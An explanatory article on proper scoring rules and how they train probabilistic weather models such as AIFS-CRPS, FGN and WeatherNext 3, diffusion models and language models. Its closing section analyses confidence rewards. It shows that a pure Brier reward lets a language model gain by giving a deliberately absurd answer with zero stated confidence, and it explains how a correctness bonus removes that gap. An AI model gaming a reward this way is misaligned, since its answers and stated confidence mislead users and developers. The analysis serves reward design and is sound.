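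### Weather models trained on the CRPS

Lang and colleagues work at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based ensemble has long been the standard for comparison. Their network, AIFS-CRPS, has 229 million parameters. It takes random noise and the two latest states of the atmosphere, and produces a possible state six hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast, and training covered up to 12 such steps, or three days. The team trained a version with a grid of about 1 degree on four draws per case, and a version with a grid of about 0.25 degrees on only two draws to save computing.

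In a comparison of 50-member forecasts between February and September 2024, the neural network AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. It often scored worse at high altitudes, which had little weight in the training score. Its individual forecasts stayed sharp, whereas an earlier version trained on squared error gradually lost small-scale detail. Expected squared error is lowest for the average of the possible storms, which is smoother than any one of them.

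According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), the centre began running a 51-member version operationally on 1 July 2025.

The almost fair score should make the spread slightly too small, by about 5% in the normal example with two draws. In the tests, however, the spread was too large for several variables outside the tropics. Lang and colleagues suspect this was because every draw started from the same state during training, while in the tests each started from a different state, with perturbations designed for the physics-based ensemble. A proper score encourages a suitable spread only in the forecasts it is applied to, and training did not include forecasts whose draws started from different states.

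Google DeepMind's weather model, FGN, is trained with the fair CRPS, using two draws. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks with about 180 million parameters each and combined their forecasts. They compared FGN with GenCast, the company's previous model, on weather from 2023. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and the average improvement was 6.5%. It also produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster, because it needs only one pass through the network for each time step, while GenCast is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps.

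FGN is much larger than GenCast and takes shorter time steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score. A smaller FGN with a single network, trained only on one-step forecasts, still beat GenCast on nearly every measure. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but the two models also differ in how they use noise.

WeatherNext 3, the successor to WeatherNext 2 (the operational form of FGN), has been running operationally in 2026. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that it improves the CRPS by roughly 5% over WeatherNext 2 for variables above the surface, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. They also report that, over the six weeks from 1 July 2026, its forecasts for the first week ahead were about 10% better above the surface than those from version 2 of the European centre's network, introduced in May 2026. That comparison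 was short, and each model was graded against a slightly different estimate of the weather.

WeatherNext 3 also shows how overfitting affects the spread. Training fits the spread to the network's errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new data, so the spread is too small for new data. Ordinary linear regression has the same problem. With 10 coefficients and 100 observations, the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise's standard deviation is about 5% below the true value, while the root-mean-square error on new data is about 5% above it.

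Rasp and colleagues compensate for too little spread with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. During training, all draws for a case have the same parts switched off, so dropout adds no spread. During forecasting, each draw has different parts switched off, which widens the ensemble. The spread for the strength and size of tropical cyclones was still too small.

### Better forecasts and the true distribution

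All these weather models score better than their predecessors, which is good evidence that they forecast better but much weaker evidence that their forecasts match the true distribution of future weather.

One reason is that FGN maximises the sum of the CRPS over individual locations and variables. Like any composite score built from single locations, this sum does not measure how places vary together. Suppose 100 stations have standard normal temperature errors with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. A forecast that treats them as independent gets the best possible CRPS at every station. But it gives the average across the stations a standard deviation of 0.10, when the true value is 0.90.

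FGN avoids this mistake surprisingly well. When Alet and colleagues scored averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, it beat GenCast by 8.7%, even though GenCast's training does target whole maps. They suggest that the design of the noise explains this. In each time step, the same 32 random numbers influence the forecast everywhere on Earth, so the network cannot easily vary each place independently. If so, the realistic correlations come from the architecture and not from a guarantee of the score. The architecture can also introduce errors, and some humidity maps show faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid.

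Tests of physical behaviour find faults that average scores miss. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four probabilistic models, three of them trained on versions of the CRPS. In the atmosphere, energy moves on balance from small swirls to larger ones. The three models without a physics-based core, including AIFS-CRPS, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer.

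The fourth, NeuralGCM, combines a physics-based core with a network and did reproduce it. However, its ensemble had less than a tenth of the expected spread at scales around 400 km, and the spread did not grow as it should. This may be because part of its training score left out waves shorter than about 500 km. The study used a single starting date in June 2021, so it cannot show how often these faults occur.

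Small errors in a one-step forecast can also build up. *AIFS-CRPS* reports good forecasts up to six weeks ahead from the coarser version. But *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) ran the ensemble model from 1 January 2024 with five random seeds and found that its forecasts of temperature near the ground became unstable after 26 days on average. The ensemble model became unstable earlier than the version trained without a probabilistic score. Training on forecasts of up to three days does not directly penalize instability over months.

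The training data also limit the networks, which learn mainly from *analyses*, estimates of past weather that a physics-based model produces from observations. Even a perfect fit would reproduce the distribution of the analyses, including their errors. Rasp and colleagues therefore added an output trained on weather station measurements. This output improved the CRPS for temperature by up to 30% over WeatherNext 2 at short lead times, at stations left out of training.

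Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, explain why the score is not conclusive. In general, strict propriety guarantees nothing about forecasts that score almost as well as the true distribution, and nobody knows the best achievable score for real weather.

### Diffusion and language models

Researchers have trained many other generative networks on kernel scores. Waghmare and Ziegel mention work by Shen and Meinshausen on engression, a method for networks that extrapolate beyond their training data, and by De Bortoli and colleagues on diffusion models. A standard diffusion model learns to remove noise by minimising squared error, which corresponds to the energy score with β = 2. At each step it learns only the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. With β below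 2, the target becomes the whole distribution of those images. Sampling from this distribution could, in principle, let a model remove the noise in fewer, larger steps.

Language models are mostly trained with the log score. They forecast the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text so far, and training maximises the log probability of the token that follows. This amounts to maximum likelihood for whole texts, just as maximising one-step-ahead log scores amounts to maximum likelihood for a whole time series.

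The true distribution here is the distribution of texts that people wrote. A model that matched it perfectly would repeat common misconceptions as often as people write them, so a good log score is no evidence that a model's statements are true.

Waghmare and Ziegel cite a 2024 study by Shao and colleagues that explored other proper scores for large language models. The Brier score of a whole text is impractical to compute because it requires summing the squared probabilities of all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Scoring one token at a time requires a sum of only 50,000 terms for each token, and the total is still a proper score for the text.

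The Brier score is a poor choice for starting from scratch, however. Networks usually compute each token's probability from an adjustable number called a logit. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient of the log score with respect to its logit is 1 − p. For the Brier score, it is

2p(1 − 2p + Σ p_t²),

where the sum runs over all tokens t. An untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000, so the Brier gradient is 25,000 times smaller. Many optimisers rescale gradients and would correct for this overall factor. But later in training, the tokens the model considers nearly impossible would still have very little influence compared with the rest. This makes the fit more resistant to errors in the text, and slower to learn rare words.

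### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also train a language model to output the probability that its answer is correct, using the negative Brier score as the reward. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let q be that probability. The reward is −(q − c)², so for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals the probability the model actually assigns to the answer being correct.

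But the model also chooses the answer, whereas propriety assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, which is better.

Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer solves the problem. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns

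p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average if the model states q = p. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly. The log score does not work as well in the same role. The 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, still less than the absurd one. A larger reward for correct answers would fix this case, but for any fixed reward, a sufficiently unlikely answer would still earn less than one that is certainly wrong.

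A model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score rewards a model for telling easy questions from hard ones. If the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, stating those figures instead of 60% improves its average Brier score from −0.24 to −0.15. However, these figures describe the questions used in training and may be wrong for other kinds of questions.
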